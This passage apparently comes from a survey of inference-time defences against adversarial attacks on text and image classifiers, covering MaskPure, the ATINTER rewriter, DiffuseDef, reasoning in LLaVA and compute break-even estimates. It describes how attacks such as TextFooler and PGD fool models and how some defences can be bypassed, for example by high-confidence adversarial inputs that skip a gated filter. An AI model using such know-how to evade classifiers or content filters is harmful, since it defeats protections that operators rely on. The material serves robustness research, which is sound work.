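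*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) combines masking with purification. It makes several copies of a text, masks 30% of the words in each, and has a language model fill the gaps. An unmodified classifier then labels the copies. Gietz and Kalita report up to 25% higher accuracy under attack than earlier work, without adversarial training. They also adapt RanMask's certificate to their method.

MaskPure can average the copies' probabilities or count each copy's top choice as a vote. If five copies give the correct class 90%, 76%, 100%, 81% and 16%, averaging gives 73% and voting gives 80%. If removing a word lowered the first four figures by a few points each, the average would fall but the vote share would stay at 80%, giving TextFooler no information about that word's importance. Voting may therefore block the attack's search without removing adversarial examples, as extreme temperatures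 do. An attack that tries many replacements at once, or that works on a copy of the system that averages probabilities, would test this.

### Rewriting and denoising text

A rewriter tries to recover the original text before it reaches the classifier. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 language model to do this and called the system ATINTER. They ran the TextFooler attack on the training texts and saved every intermediate version. If the attack changed "a gripping film" first to "a gripping movie" and then to "a seizing movie", the rewriter would learn to turn both versions back into the original. They also trained it to leave unaltered texts unchanged.

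On SST-2, the share of BERT's correct predictions that stayed correct under TextFooler rose from 4.8% to 24.0%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On AG News, the share rose from 18.2% to 73.0%. The rewriter also undid some character edits, although its training examples contained only synonym swaps.

ATINTER's main advantage is that it can protect a classifier without access to its weights. Gupta and colleagues applied the rewriter trained for BERT on SST-2 to other classifiers and tasks without retraining anything. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack by TextFooler.

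| Classifier | Task | Without rewriter | With rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 5.0 | 25.1 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 2.9 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT | SST-2 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes | 10.7 | 29.3 |
| BERT | AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| BERT | MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Protection transferred well between classifiers and between two sets of film reviews. It was much weaker on news, where a rewriter trained on the news task had reached 73.0%. There was almost no protection on MNLI, a task of judging how two sentences relate.

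Processing an input took 95 milliseconds with ATINTER and 22 with SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier's last layer. Larger rewriters gave better protection. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the share of predictions that withstood the attacks was 20.4% with no defence, 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, 29.4% with 220 million and 45.9% with three billion. The largest rewriter has about 27 times as many parameters as the BERT classifier it protects. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the rewriter, and advise anyone who deploys it to do so.

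DiffuseDef reduces the extra computation by cleaning the classifier's features instead of the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, add one transformer layer between a classifier's encoder and its final layer, and train it to predict random noise added to the features. Inference then has four steps:

1. Run the encoder once to get the text's features.
2. Make ten copies of the features and add a little noise to each.
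3. Use the new layer to remove noise from every copy, five times in a row.
4. Average the copies and classify the result.

DiffuseDef runs the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation in a text classifier, only once. It needs 267 billion arithmetic operations for a text of 256 tokens, compared with 46 billion for plain BERT and 459 billion for SAFER or RanMask with ten copies. Using one denoising step instead of five reduces DiffuseDef's total to 96 billion. Accuracy barely depended on the number of steps when the system averaged ten copies, so one step may be almost as good as five.

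Adding DiffuseDef to a classifier trained with FreeLB++ raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On AG News, removing one part of the inference procedure lowered accuracy under attack to 64.2% (without the ten copies) or 57.1% (without denoising). Replacing the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one lowered it only to 80.3%.

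White-box attacks were much more successful. On IMDB, DiffuseDef had 50.3% accuracy under T-PGD, a version of PGD for text, and 28.2% under SemAttack, compared with 15.5% and 3.4% for FreeLB++ alone. The attacks follow different rules, so the gap between 82.1% and 28.2% does not measure masking directly. But Li and colleagues found that deleting a word changed the defended classifier's scores less, which makes it harder for TextFooler to find important words. Some of the gain under TextFooler could therefore come from hindering its search.

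An attack designed for the denoising process would help show how robust text purification is. Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogued 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences and found no adaptive diffusion-based attack on DiffuseDef, MaskPure or an earlier text purifier. They therefore regard these defences as unaudited. Similar attacks on image defences showed that robustness had been greatly overestimated, so the published figures for text purification are best read as upper limits.

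### Longer reasoning

Generative models can use extra computation by reasoning in words before they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested whether this makes them harder to fool with altered images. It ran three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 200 photographs altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

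| Adversarial training | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Light, image encoder only (FARE) | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Extensive, encoder and full model | 62.0 | 73.0 |

The paper concludes that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust, because they can still interpret the altered image well enough to reason about it. These figures alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. The undefended model's gain of 6.5 points misses the paper's strict threshold for statistical significance but would pass the more common one, and it differs from FARE's gain by only six photographs. Two larger undefended models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5.0 and 0.5 points.

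A white-box test gives clearer evidence. The experimenters prompted the model to trust a written description over the image, and lengthened the prompt by repeating the description. With five repetitions, PGD at 64/255 needed an average of 63 steps instead of 25 to fool the most robust model. For the undefended model, the average rose only from 6 to 7. In another experiment, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after adversarial fine-tuning of its image encoder. In these tests, extra inference compute added to the benefit of robust training but did not replace it.

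### When adversarial training becomes cheaper

We can estimate how soon adversarial training saves more computation than it uses. Suppose a developer trains a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each image takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per epoch, and the whole run takes about 1.5 × 10⁷ forward passes.

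Ten-step PGD training adds ten forward and ten backward passes per image and epoch, or 1.5 × 10⁸ forward passes in total. Smoothing with 100 copies adds almost nothing in training but 99 forward passes to every query. The two use equal amounts of extra computation after

1.5 × 10⁸ / 99 ≈ 1.5 million queries

A content filter that handles 1,000 posts per second would reach the break-even point of 1.5 million queries in about 25 minutes, while a laboratory that classifies 300 images a day would take nearly 14 years. The break-even point depends strongly on the number of copies. If the operator certifies every image with 100,000 copies, adversarial training uses less total compute after only 1,500 queries. Compared with a defence that adds a single forward pass, adversarial training uses less only after 150 million queries.

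The same calculation works for text. Fine-tuning BERT on 120,000 AG News articles for ten epochs takes as much compute as 3.6 million forward passes. Li and colleagues measured FreeLB++ at 10.5 times the ordinary training time, which would add about 34 million passes. SAFER with ten copies adds nine passes per article classified, so FreeLB++ uses less total compute after about 3.8 million articles. DiffuseDef on an ordinary classifier adds 4.8 passes per article and a short extra training run, so FreeLB++ uses less total compute than DiffuseDef after about 6.3 million articles.

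These figures cover only computation, and the defences also differ in the protection they give. FreeLB++ provides no certificate and had much lower accuracy than DiffuseDef under TextFooler. The developer also has to repeat adversarial training whenever they retrain the classifier, so for a service that updates its model every month, the comparison should include only one month's queries.

An operator can reduce inference compute by running the defence only on some inputs, such as those the ordinary classifier labels with low confidence. If 1% of queries go through 100-copy smoothing, the break-even point rises to about 150 million. But the PGD experiments on flat regions showed that attackers can make a classifier give wrong labels with high confidence, and those inputs would skip the defence.
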